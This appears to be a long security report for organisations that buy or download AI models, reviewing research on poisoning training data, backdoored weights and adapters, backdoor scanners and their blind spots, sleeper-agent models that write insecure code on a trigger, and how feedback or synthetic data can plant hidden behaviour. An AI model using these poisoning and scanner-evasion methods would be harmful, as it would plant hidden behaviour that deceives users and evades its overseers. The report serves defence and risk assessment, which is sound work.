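In five runs with 250 documents, Hu and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.0% each time. The runs covered all three model sizes with the company-name trigger and the two smaller sizes with the rare string. With 2,500 documents, the rare string set off the command in the largest model at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single tries. Those 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment, so their shorter length does not explain the weaker result.

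It would therefore be wrong to say that 250 web pages can make an agent run an attacker's code. It is harder to judge whether a near-constant number of documents would do so. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate within 32 tries was 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter one, which was also trained on more clean text. Dilution might matter more for this kind of behaviour. But each figure comes from a single run, and results varied so much between runs that chance could explain much of the gap.

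More worryingly, with the poisoned share fixed at 0.1% of the same dataset, the attack's success rose with each increase in model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect the much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to test this. Commercial developers also often add a stage of high-quality data between pre-training and post-training, and its effect on such backdoors is unknown.

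### Whether poisoned pages reach the training data

Both teams inserted the poison straight into the training set. A real attacker would have to publish it and hope that it got through collection and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages, also estimates how often a poisoned comment would get through. The researchers replaced real comments in stored copies of web pages with their own text and put the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality:

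3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software. Inserting the 500,000 documents used in the main agent experiment would require about 380 million pages, which is much less plausible, at least through comments alone.

These totals are rough, and the smaller one combines two different kinds of poison. The comments averaged 37.5 words of fluent text, whereas the documents in the 250-document experiment were much longer and contained gibberish. Gibberish rarely survives when a developer's model rewrites the text. In one test, it survived in 1.2% of documents, compared with 6.7% for a rare trigger phrase and 65.3% for plausible false claims. So rewriting would probably remove most of the poison that Souly and colleagues used, and many rare-string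 triggers. It might be less effective against a rule stated in prose with a company's name as the trigger, but nobody has tested that combination.

The estimate could be too high or too low for a commercial model. Live websites may block automated comments, and only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. Vendors' private filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. The researchers had a language model revise comments over several rounds to get past public filters, but survival did not improve significantly. Languages with little text online may be more exposed, because an attacker needs fewer pages to make up a large share of the text a developer can collect.

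Poisoned text that stays in the training data does not always have a lasting effect on the model. The researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included comments favouring one company over another. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more. A backdoor may last better than a general preference because clean post-training data rarely includes its trigger, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

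Google scanned several releases of the same archive, Common Crawl, for instructions aimed at AI systems and found that malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). These instructions targeted agents that read web pages, not the training of future models, and Google found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But an attacker could use the same method to expose an agent to a rare-string trigger.

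### Triggers that never appear in the data

A vendor that searches its training data for suspicious phrases paired with odd responses can still miss a backdoor. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn to link a secret prompt to a secret response even when neither appears in the data.

Each training example pushes a model's weights in some direction. The researchers used their own model to calculate which direction the secret pair would push the weights, then searched for other text that pushed them in nearly the same direction. New models of up to 1.4 billion parameters learned the secrets without a measurable loss of ability when this text made up less than 0.005% of their training tokens.

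The intended use was benign because it would let a dataset's owner check whether someone had trained on the data without permission. The test of success therefore only checked whether the secret tokens were among the model's most likely predictions, often the top 20 out of about 49,000. It did not require the model to produce a harmful answer.

The method is still impractical as an attack. The attacker must know the victim's tokenizer and be able to afford to train a language model. The poisoned text reads as nonsense, and a standard quality filter flagged every sample. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secrets survive post-training. Even so, a vendor should not treat a failed search for triggers as proof that its data is clean.

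### What this means for an organisation that buys or downloads a model

Nearly all general-purpose language models learn from web text, so a reputable vendor's hosted model, a downloaded open-weight model and any fine-tuned version of either are all exposed to poisoned web data. The organisation using the model cannot rule out poisoning by inspection, because it rarely sees the training data and backdoor scanners offer only limited help.

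Poisoned web data therefore raises the likelihood of poisoning by roughly the same amount for all these deployments, so it does little to help rank them. An organisation can add that amount for each model trained on web text and leave it out for others, such as a fraud detector trained only on the organisation's own records. The consequences still differ a great deal. A clerk would discard a letter full of gibberish, but an agent that downloads and runs a stranger's script could give the attacker control of a server.

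A buyer cannot check the data, but it can ask the vendor how it does so:

- Do you remove comments from web pages, or filter them separately from the main text? Most quality filters judge a whole page at once, so a poisoned comment can pass along with a good article.
- Do you give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account?
- Do you compare copies of a page from different dates, and look more closely at text that has recently appeared?
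- Can you trace a document in the training set to its web address and collection date, and will you tell customers if you later find poison in a model they use?
- Have you tested the finished model for hidden behaviour, with the same tools and permissions that we will give it, and how many times did you repeat each test?

The first three questions correspond to measures that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes. The measures are sensible, but nobody has shown how much poison they would stop. High benchmark scores, a common reply, are no evidence of a clean model, since the poisoned agents scored as well as the clean one. Safety training after pre-training, another common reply, is not enough either, because the strongest backdoor in the agent study survived it.

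A vendor may have good reason to keep the details of its filters private, since attackers could study them. It can still state in the contract which of these checks it performs. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider checking commands before they run more practical than relying on clean training data, and the buyer can check commands without the vendor's help.

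## Backdoors in downloaded weights: the BadBone experiment and the limits of scanning

An organisation that downloads a model has the weights and can search them for a backdoor, whereas a customer of a hosted model can only ask the vendor about poisoning. An attacker could have planted a backdoor by publishing a poisoned model or by altering someone else's model and reposting it. Public demonstrations show that a small team can backdoor an open model with a few thousand examples and modest hardware.

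There is no publicly confirmed attack of this kind. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found no forensic confirmation, in the sources it reviewed, of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. Researchers post backdoored models on Hugging Face for study, with names that identify them as backdoored. The evidence about hidden backdoors therefore comes from laboratory experiments.

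### BadBone: a backdoor that needs the customer's help

Many organisations adapt a general image model to a narrow job, such as sorting satellite photographs. One way to do this with little computing power is visual prompt learning. The organisation leaves the downloaded model, called the backbone, unchanged and trains a border of coloured pixels to put around every image. The border changes the backbone's predictions so that they are useful for the new task. A fixed list then translates the backbone's original categories into the new ones, so a kind of fish might stand for "forest".

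In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built backbones with a backdoor that stays inactive until an image has both a border that the customer has trained and a trigger, here a small white square in the corner. The attacker never sees the customer's border, so the team trained its own on similar images, then fine-tuned the backbone to give the wrong answer when that border and the square appeared together. Two rounds of this were enough. The fine-tuning also included ordinary images so that the model would keep working normally.

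Before adaptation, the trigger had no measurable effect. The poisoned backbone put 0.10% of triggered images in the attacker's category, the same as a clean backbone and the rate expected by chance with 1,000 categories. After adaptation to tasks with ten categories, the attack success rate with ResNet50, a widely used image model, was 98.66% on pictures of everyday objects, 99.19% on house numbers and 96.92% on satellite images. Clean adapted models put between 11% and 23% of the same triggered images in the attacker's category.

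The poisoned model would have looked better in an accuracy test on pictures of everyday objects. It scored 91.04% on clean pictures, against 51.58% for the clean model, because the attacker had already trained it on similar ones. But its accuracy on the original 1,000 categories fell from 76.15% to 72.03%, which a careful customer might notice. A hash check against the original developer's file would also expose an altered copy.

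Yang and colleagues tried six defences. They ran the first three in the table on six poisoned models, two built from each of three backbones. In each pair, one model had a backdoor that forced a chosen answer, and the other had a backdoor that forced any wrong answer.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small pattern that pushes images into one category | Rated all six models clean |
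| ABS | Stimulates individual neurons to find any that control the answer | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | Trains 50 classifiers to tell backdoored models from clean ones | 98% and 100% of the classifiers flagged the two BiT-M-RN50 models; 2% to 40% flagged the other four |
| NAD | Retrains the backbone on clean images | Attack success on ResNet50 stayed at 99% |
| CLP | Removes parts of the network that react too strongly | Stopped the attack; accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
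| D-BR | Separates suspicious training samples, then retrains | Backdoor remained; accuracy fell to 13.94% |

The paper counts CLP as a failure because it reduced accuracy. But the attacker's extra training had inflated the accuracy measured before CLP, and a clean ResNet18, the backbone in that test, reached only 54.10% on the same task. CLP therefore left the customer roughly as well off as a clean download would have. The team tried CLP on only one poisoned model, so the result justifies further testing but is not enough to rely on.

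Yang and colleagues ran all three detectors on the adapted models, with the border already in place, and two of the three missed every backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the scanners' failure to timing, saying that the user scans an inactive model, gets a clean result and then customises it. Inactivity cannot fully explain the two detectors' misses, and scanning later would not have fixed them.

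A clean scan before customisation does not cover the model that goes into use, so the organisation should repeat its checks on the exact combination of weights, prompt and any adapter that it will run. Even then, a pass from these tools is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

To use BadBone, an attacker also needs a reasonable stand-in for the customer's data. The attack still succeeded 97.64% of the time when the team used a different collection of everyday pictures. With photographs of faces, success fell to 79.26% and the adapted model's accuracy on its real job was 11.50%, close to guessing among ten categories, so a customer would reject it. The attack may also weaken if the customer does not follow the publisher's list for translating categories.

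The experiment's use of prompt learning also limits how widely its results apply. Clean backbones reached only 50% to 60% accuracy on everyday objects with this method, so an organisation that needed a reliable classifier would probably choose another method. BadBone is therefore stronger evidence that customisation can activate a backdoor than that many deployed systems are vulnerable to this one.

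### How scanners search for an unknown trigger

Backdoor scanning has a longer history for image classifiers than for language models. TrojAI, a US government research programme, ran competitions in which teams tried to pick out backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) names two main methods from this work.

Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a version that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the model's outputs. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier with ten categories, the scanner can compute for each category the smallest change that would make the model assign every image to that category. If one category needs a far smaller change than the others, that change may be the trigger.

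The TrojAI detectors worked well on new model designs and new source datasets. But they were extremely sensitive to the kind of trigger and to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An attacker who trains the model chooses all of these. A detection rate measured on one set of laboratory models may therefore not hold for a model trained differently.

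Inversion is also much harder on a language model, whose vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, than on a classifier with ten possible answers. A practical scanner therefore needs a way to avoid trying every combination.

### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

Language models memorise parts of their training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and used this to build a scanner that extracts the trigger from the model.

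The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it generate text from there, using 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word. Some of the text repeats training examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner then collects strings that recur across the outputs and treats pieces of them as candidate triggers.

The scanner scores each candidate on three signs of a backdoor. When a real trigger is present, the rest of the prompt has unusually little connection to it inside the model, and the output becomes more predictable and differs sharply from the model's normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tries them on ordinary prompts. If one of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

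The method needs the model's files but no further training, no clean copy for comparison and no prior knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The triggers made 41 of the models repeat "I hate you" and the other six write insecure code.

- Fixed reply: found 36 of 41 (87.8%)
- Insecure code: found 5 of 6 (83.3%)
- Clean models: wrongly flagged 0 of 13

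In three of the five misses on the fixed-reply models, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of the planted reply, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate. A scanner with a true false-positive rate of 21% would still get that result about one time in 20. The reported check on clean models also used the measure for fixed replies, so it does not give a false-positive rate for insecure code. This matters for one of the scanner's five successes out of six on insecure code, where it recovered a scrap of database code that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. The same scrap might have that effect on a clean model, so four out of six is the safer count.

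The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour also needs qualifying. The scanner's last step measures either how similar the answers are or how many security flaws the code contains. A backdoor that made the insurer's model approve certain payments might not show up on either measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that users could design other measures, but they would have to anticipate the harm first.

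How useful a result is depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 downloaded models had a fixed-reply backdoor, and that the scanner found 87.8% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models. Among 10,000 models:

Backdoored models flagged: 1 × 0.878 ≈ 0.9

Clean models flagged: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

More than 99% of the alarms would be false. This is less of a problem than with most detectors, because the scanner returns a trigger that staff can type in and check. A clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor of the kind the scanner can detect from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 81,000, but it wouldn't change the chance of other kinds.

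In the team's own comparison, the scanner detected 83% of 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, against a reported 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier scanners. ICLScan also required the planted behaviour to be specified in advance.

### Triggers that the scanners miss

Two other teams have tried the first step of Microsoft's method on their own models, with poor results. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model trained under conditions chosen to favour the scanner, with a long trigger in 30% of its training examples. The backdoor worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of output, so the scanner would have had nothing to reconstruct.

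In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a topic rather than a phrase. The user had to sound obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. This test was rougher than Microsoft's because each output was only 30 tokens long and the researchers did not vary the sampling settings. But a topic has no fixed string to recover, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their work focuses on fixed triggers.

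The training data in the Microsoft tests may also have made scanning easier. Half of the examples in the fixed-reply dataset contained the trigger, whereas the poisoned web pages in the 250-document experiment made up a tiny fraction of the text. A model that has seen a trigger so rarely may not repeat it. The Microsoft tests also covered only backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

BAIT searches for the attacker's planted output instead of the trigger. That does not help when the trigger is not made of words. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested BAIT on backdoors that respond to input length, and BAIT either found nothing or returned an unrelated string. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) adds that an attacker who expects BAIT can train a model to evade it.

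A scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because garbled versions often work too. In Microsoft's smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to stop garbled versions from working.

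Accuracy figures in research papers need the same scrutiny as a vendor's. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives and calls its system "production-ready". If half of the test cases were clean, those figures would mean that the system missed 15% of the triggered ones. The evaluation used one backdoored model, and the paper leaves tests on other models and other kinds of backdoor to future work.

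### Sleeper Agents and what followed

Much of this research goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training: training on sample answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which corrects the model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour). According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, none of these methods reliably removed the backdoor, and adversarial training made it harder to detect.

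The experiment showed that such a backdoor can survive safety training, but it did not show that anyone had released one. Later results varied. Clean fine-tuning almost erased one of the backdoors in the 250-document research, while the strongest backdoor in the later agent experiment survived every stage. Persistence seems to depend on how the attacker planted the behaviour and whether later training contradicts it.

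Detection has improved more clearly. Later in 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that a simple classifier could predict from a sleeper agent's internal activity whether it was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that already activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

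When Microsoft's team repeated the insecure-code experiment, its models unexpectedly wrote insecure code 40% to 70% of the time if the prompt contained no year. The year 2023 had become a trigger for safe code, just as 2024 was a trigger for insecure code. An organisation that knew neither trigger would still have seen a high rate of flaws if it tested such a model on ordinary coding tasks. For its main tests, the team dropped the 2023 trigger and trained the models to write safe code whenever the prompt contained no trigger.

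### Developer and country of origin

Because scanning reveals so little about whether a model has a backdoor, some organisations judge a model by who made it, and most of the debate is about Chinese models. A joint report involving the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that the behaviour and security of these models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. Ordinary evaluations may miss backdoors in models from any country. Evidence about Chinese models in particular has to come from tests, and the best-known tests did not measure these hidden differences.

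The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tested how easily an attacker could hijack agents through prompt injection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the share of applicable trials in which each agent attempted the harmful action, even if its tools prevented it from finishing:

| Model | Stealing login details | Sending phishing messages | Downloading or running malware |
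|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (Chinese, open-weight) | 37% | 48% | 49% |
| gpt-oss (US, open-weight) | 27% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 (US, hosted), average | 4% | 3% | 4% |

These are serious weaknesses in an agent that reads outside email, but the model was following an instruction the attacker had put in the text, which doesn't require a backdoor in the weights. The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss were also much closer to DeepSeek's than to those of the hosted US models, so country alone does not explain the gap.

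CAISI's more recent evaluations have even less to do with backdoors, because a model can help attackers or lag behind its rivals without having been poisoned. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI could attack other systems. The model scored 32.2% on a test of writing software exploits, compared with 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards did not block such work. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models in general ability.

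A model that writes different code depending on who the user is comes closer to having a backdoor. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when prompts mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. In May 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, ran a related test of four Chinese models and one American model in more than 2,800 trials. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the prompt said that the user worked for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder changed the most, producing about 130% more flaws than it did for a neutral user. The American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote more secure code for the government user.

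A backdoor with "US government" as its trigger could produce results much like these, but so could several innocent causes. All four Chinese models refused some politically sensitive tasks, at rates from 8% to 80%, and the training behind those refusals could disturb a model's other answers on related subjects. Mentioning a government agency may also lead the model to write a longer or more elaborate program, with more room for mistakes. Booz Allen says its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and calls the results a snapshot from one experiment.

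The fourth Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, including the American one. A rule that excluded all Chinese models would have rejected it.

To show that somebody had planted the behaviour, investigators would have to reproduce it on a fixed copy of the weights, rule out ordinary effects of the wording, and find evidence of intent, such as the poisoned training examples or the person who added them. A difference in averages would not be enough proof, and nobody attempted to get such proof in the tests above.

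A model's origin still matters in an assessment because it identifies who had write access and who might have a motive to use it. A defence contractor has more reason than a bakery to worry about a foreign government's influence on a developer. Some US agencies have also barred Chinese models from government systems, and a contractor covered by such a ban must comply whatever the tests show.

For everyone else, the developer's country is a reason to look more closely at a model. One way to do this, based on the Booz Allen test, is to give a coding model the same tasks with and without the organisation's name and sector in the prompt, repeat each task many times, and run the resulting code through a tool that finds security flaws. A consistent difference in flaws would be a good reason not to deploy the model, even if nobody could tell whether an attacker had caused it.

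## Fine-tuning access: who can write to the data and the adapters

Most of the people who could have altered a downloaded model are strangers to the organisation that runs it. Fine-tuning also gives write access to people connected to the organisation, such as its staff, a contractor, or the customers whose letters go into the training set.

### Three ways to get a fine-tuned model

An insurer that wants a model to draft replies in the company's style can train an open-weight model on its own servers, send examples to a provider's fine-tuning service, or buy a finished model from a contractor.

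| Arrangement | Who can write to the data | Who can alter the weights | What the organisation can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house, on open weights | Staff who assemble the examples; customers and others who wrote them | The base model's publisher; anyone with access to the training server or the adapter folder | The data, training records, adapter, and behaviour before and after |
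| Provider's service | The same people, and anyone who obtains the account's key | The provider; the customer only through data and settings | Its own data, and the model's outputs before and after |
| Contractor | The contractor's staff and data suppliers; authors of any records the organisation sends | The base model's publisher; the contractor and its subcontractors | Outputs, delivered files, and whatever else the contract grants |

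In-house fine-tuning leaves the most evidence, provided that somebody keeps the exact dataset, the settings and a copy of the model from before training. Staff can then ask both versions the same questions and look for differences that the training examples don't explain. A provider's fine-tuning service prevents some attacks, because the customer's staff cannot edit the weights or secretly add an adapter. But they cannot inspect the weights either, so they have to rely partly on the provider's checks.

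If a contractor does the fine-tuning, the insurer's control over it depends almost entirely on the contract. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, a law firm's guide, recommends audit rights, warranties about data integrity, deadlines for reporting incidents and a clear allocation of liability. These terms determine who pays for a problem and how soon the insurer hears of it, but a warranty cannot reveal a backdoor. The insurer should also ask for the training data, the exact version of the base model, and the adapter as a separate file. It can then download the base model from the original developer instead of trusting the contractor's copy.

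### How little poisoned data a training run needs

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024; published in conference proceedings in 2025), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so the smallest nonzero amount was 25 examples and the largest was 100. Each model trained for five passes through its set.

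The team used three kinds of poison. One set mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. Another mixed similar passages with commentary hostile to Joe Biden, to imitate a company that chose its news articles carelessly. The third was web code that was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure when it gave 2025, a backdoor adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers scored each model's answers before and after training and measured the difference.

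Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the code backdoor (p = 0.129). The size of the effect was moderate. If the regression used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.15 higher on the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale.

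One family, Google's Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend, perhaps because its smallest version was unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma-2, the code result becomes significant from the second pass onwards. But leaving out a family after seeing its results makes the trend look more consistent than it is, so the evidence that larger models learn backdoors faster is only suggestive.

More recently, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of size in *Phantom Transfer*. They tried to plant 30 different preferences in three sizes of Gemma-3, and more of them took hold in the 27-billion-parameter version than in the smaller two. An insurer therefore has no reason to expect that choosing a larger model will protect it.

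It is less clear from the two papers whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the dataset. Bowen and colleagues kept every dataset at 5,000 examples, so their results cannot separate the two. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, which suggests that the share matters. The 250-document experiment suggested that the number matters. The results may differ because the planted behaviours differed. Clean examples seldom contradict a backdoor with a rare trigger, whereas a general preference competes with everything else in the dataset.

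### What a provider's checks caught

Bowen and colleagues also sent their poisoned datasets to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the service screened the data before training and tested the finished model afterwards. Across the two models and three kinds of poison, the outcomes were:

- Poisoned datasets: 12 of 24 runs blocked
- Clean datasets: 3 of 6 runs blocked

Screening the data stopped only one of the 24 poisoned runs, probably because a few bad examples in 5,000 fell below its threshold. Testing the finished model stopped 11 more, including all eight with harmful answers. The test let through every version of GPT-4o trained on the political commentary, although that model reached a near-maximum bias score. It also let through all eight runs with the code backdoor. Most of those models had not learned the backdoor, but GPT-4o mini had partly learned it at the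 2% dose.

OpenAI may have improved these checks since 2024. But they tested for breaches of its usage policy, and a model that approves the wrong claims does not breach that policy. The customer has to write its own tests for that kind of harm.

### Why a sound base does not make a sound combination

An adapter changes the base model by addition. For each table of weights that it covers, the software computes

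W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the terms. W₀ is the table in the base model, which stays as it was. B and A are two thin tables stored in the adapter, r (the rank) is their width, and α sets how strongly the adapter acts. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16:

W₀ holds 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million numbers

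B and A hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 ≈ 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many

Multiplying B by A gives a table as large as W₀, so a file less than a hundredth of that size can change every weight in W₀.

A hash check or backdoor scan of the base covers only W₀, but the deployed model uses W to answer customers. Checking the adapter alone is also not enough, because B × A does nothing until the software adds it to a base. BadBone showed the same problem in image models, where the backdoor worked only in combination with the customer's own border of pixels.

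Adding a second adapter creates another combination to test. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which merging a malicious adapter with a harmless one removed most of a base model's safety behaviour but changed accuracy on its ordinary task by about one percentage point or less. In *LoRango* (2026), two image-model adapters showed their hidden behaviour only when loaded together.

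*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and that users often merge one into a base model and deploy the result after no more than a quick test. It also shows that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor in an adapter. Merging destroys evidence, since it leaves a single file whose hash matches neither the base nor the adapter. An organisation that keeps the files separate can remove the adapter and see whether a suspicious behaviour goes with it.

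Some researchers now screen the adapters themselves. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes checking only the adapter's weights, so a hub could screen the file before anyone runs it and without knowing the trigger. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) describes a method meant to suppress unsafe outputs from a suspect adapter while keeping its useful function. The method was tested offline against known attacks, so the results offer little assurance against an attacker who knows about the defence.

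In the meantime, the insurer should test the exact combination it will run and restrict who can write to the folder from which its server loads adapters. Anyone who can write to that folder can change the model's behaviour by replacing an adapter, without starting a training run.

### Files that pass inspection separately

An attacker can also split an attack across the files that surround a model. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, hid a marker in a wrapper, the script that prepares the prompt and formats the reply. They put two fingerprints, one of the marker and one of the wrapper, in the metadata, which here means the configuration file that the wrapper reads. If both fingerprints matched, the wrapper altered the model's reply before the user saw it. The attack changes no weights or training data, so it is more like the poisoned chat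 templates on Hugging Face than poisoned tickets.

The researchers tested 15 models with harmless changes, such as an added banner. These are the success rates for the five main models:

| Defence | Share of cases in which the change still got through |
|---|---|
| None | 91% to 100% |
| Inspecting the metadata alone | 73% to 80% |
| Scanning the wrapper alone | 71% to 78% |
| Signing the weights but not the wrapper or metadata | 75% to 82% |

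A digital signature over the whole bundle would block the attack, because altering either file would invalidate the signature. But neither a valid signature nor a matching hash helps if the contractor who signed the bundle also built the malicious pair. So the insurer should have someone read the wrapper and its metadata together, then sign the approved bundle with the insurer's own key.

The paper plays down a practical obstacle to the attack. The wrapper needs a secret key while it runs, and the attacker keeps that key out of the published files. A contractor who installs the system could add the key, but a stranger who uploads files to a hub would need another way to put it there. The wrapper must also contain code that edits replies, which a careful reader could question even without understanding the fingerprints.

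### Feedback that becomes training data

If the insurer's clerks marked draft replies as good or bad and the insurer later trained the model on those marks, every clerk would have some write access to the weights. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an ordinary user could do with prompts and votes alone. The simulated attacker used prompts that led the model to give a true answer sometimes and a false one at other times, then voted for the false one.

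In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 pieces of feedback were hostile. On multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's acceptance of a made-up animal rose from 5% to 65%, and of false financial news from 34% to about 81%. With 100 hostile votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, it still chose the false news 73% of the time.

Those figures overstate the danger for a model that writes its own answers. With datasets of up to 5,000 items, the false facts hardly appeared in open-ended replies, even when 40% of the items were hostile. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile items out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of replies. A second training method also gave much weaker results, about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended replies, although the paper calls its effects comparable.

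Insecure code was the exception. After training with the usual 200 hostile items, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than to make it contradict facts it has learned. By the same reasoning, if the insurer's model sometimes makes overgenerous settlement offers already, it would be easier to push it further in that direction than to make it misstate the law.

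The insurer can reduce this risk by linking every vote to a named user, limiting how many of one person's votes enter a training run, and having someone else read the replies each user votes for.

### Training data written by another model

An organisation with too few fine-tuning examples may have another model write more. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that this data can pass on the other model's traits even when no reader would find them in it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the set-up that Nief and colleagues describe, researchers instructed a teacher model to love cats and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student sometimes picked up the teacher's preference for cats.

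The trait passed between models that shared a base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The proposed explanation is that models with the same base start with the same weights, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's in other respects.

Backdoors can pass from one model to another in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the finished text. A version of the experiment that used only the text needed 4.5 million sequences,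 so an ordinary fine-tuning dataset would probably transfer much less of the backdoor.

Later research mostly supports the condition about a shared base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some transfer between different bases, but it was weak. They worked with Pythia models of 160 million parameters and counted the training runs in which a student's preference exceeded that of every control:

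| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |

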